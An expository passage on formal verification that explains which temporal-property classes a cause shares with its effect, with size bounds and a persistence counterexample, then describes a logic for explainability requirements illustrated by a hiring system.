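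### What kinds of cause can an effect have?

A cause usually comes before its effect, but this is hard to apply to temporal properties. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber point out in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) that we cannot say "infinitely often a" happens before "infinitely often b". They ask instead whether a cause is always in the same class as its effect under Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's classification of temporal properties.

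We need only finitely many steps to see that a run violates a safety property, such as "the doors never open between floors", or satisfies a guarantee property, such as "the elevator eventually reaches the top". The table also gives the size of the cause, measured by the number of states a machine needs to recognise it. These are worst-case sizes for a fixed effect and a system of n states, and they leave out constant factors in the exponent.

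| Class of effect | Typical form | Is the cause always in the same class? | Size of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | always p | yes | 2ⁿ |
| Guarantee | eventually p | yes | 2ⁿ |
| Recurrence | always eventually p | yes | 3ⁿ |
| Persistence | eventually always p | no | nⁿ |
| Reactivity (all ω-regular properties) | combinations of recurrence and persistence | yes | nⁿ |

Carelli and colleagues use topology to prove the results for safety, guarantee and recurrence under a range of orderings. For safety and the ordering by inclusion, a direct argument also works. Suppose that a run is not protected. Then E fails on some run u that is at least as near, and the failure is visible after, say, k steps. Any run that begins with the same k steps as the unprotected one is unprotected too, because the run that follows u for k steps and then receives the actual inputs forever is at least as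 near, and E fails on it. A violation of the cause is therefore visible after finitely many steps, so the cause is a safety property.

Their counterexample for persistence has a single input a, which is on at every moment of the actual run. The effect is "a is always on, or at some time a is off and then on at the next step". The only runs without this effect are those where a is on for some finite time, possibly zero, and then off forever. The cause is "a is on infinitely often":

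- If a is on infinitely often in some run, it is also on infinitely often in every nearer run. Each of those runs either has a always on or has a moment when a goes from off to on, so the effect holds.
- If a is on only finitely often, there is a run at least as near where a is on without a break until its last moment on and then off forever. The effect fails there.

The effect is an obligation property, meaning a combination of safety and guarantee properties, and every obligation property is also a persistence property. But its cause, an "infinitely often" property, is neither, so an effect in either class can have a cause outside that class.

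The sizes in the table grow quickly. For a system with 20 states, 2ⁿ is about a million, 3ⁿ is about 3.5 billion, and nⁿ is about 10²⁶. These are worst cases, which Carelli and colleagues prove are unavoidable as the system grows.

The size of the cause can grow even faster with the size of the effect, at a doubly exponential rate. In one example, the system may output any binary word of n digits over and over, and the effect is roughly that this word also occurs in the input. A run is protected only if the effect holds whatever the system outputs, so the input must contain every n-digit word. A machine that checks this must remember which words it has seen, and for n = 5 there are 32 words and more than four billion possible sets of them. The algorithm that Finkbeiner and colleagues published in 2024 already has the minimum number of exponentials, so later algorithms can improve only on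 smaller factors.

### Knowing what would have made a difference

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, October 2025) adds knowledge to the combination of time and counterfactuals. The aim is to state, and automatically verify, that a system's users can find out why it treated them as it did. In this logic, an agent knows something at a moment if it is true on every run that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one based on their observations so far.

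Their example is a hiring system that goes through endless rounds. In each round, an applicant applies with a certain profession and gender, and a recruiter has a preference for both. The applicant gets an offer if they match the preference. In one version of the system, the applicant sees the preference after the decision, and in the other they never see it. The main requirement is:

- Always, if the applicant gets no offer, there is a pair of attributes such that the applicant knows: "If I had applied with these, I might have got the offer."

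Suppose a woman applies for an IT job, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If she sees the preference, she knows that applying for sales would have got her the offer. If she doesn't see it, she can't distinguish this run from one where the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting. For every pair of attributes, she can't rule out a run on which that pair would have failed. The requirement distinguishes the two versions even though the applicant can do the same things in both.

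Each agent can have their own ordering of runs. The applicant can't change her gender, so we might treat runs where it is different as inaccessible to her. If the recruiter wanted a man, then no counterfactual about her attributes explains the rejection from her point of view, but one may still explain it from the recruiter's.

Finkbeiner and Siber also propose a weaker requirement, on which the applicant need only know that some attributes would have helped, without knowing which ones. Their formula lists the pairs of attributes in the antecedent, roughly "if I had applied with this pair, or that pair, or another, I might have got the offer". The applicant did apply with one of the listed pairs, so the antecedent is already true, and by centering the counterfactual is true only if the applicant got the offer. The formula therefore fails after every rejection, even when the applicant knows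 exactly which attributes would have helped, so it isn't weaker than the main requirement. We can repair it by moving "or" out of the antecedent, so that the applicant must know that at least one of several counterfactuals is true, one for each pair.

The 2025 logic includes Lewis's operators and the stronger ones for partial orderings, and it allows counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals and temporal operators. But because it builds on LTL, it can no longer express every ω-regular property. Finkbeiner and Siber show that a computer can decide whether a finite system meets any given requirement in this logic by translating the requirement into a first-order logic that compares moments on different traces. Again, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the worst-case time, because the tower's height grows with the nesting of counterfactuals and knowledge operators. The hiring requirements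 have only a few nested operators, so they avoid the worst of this growth.
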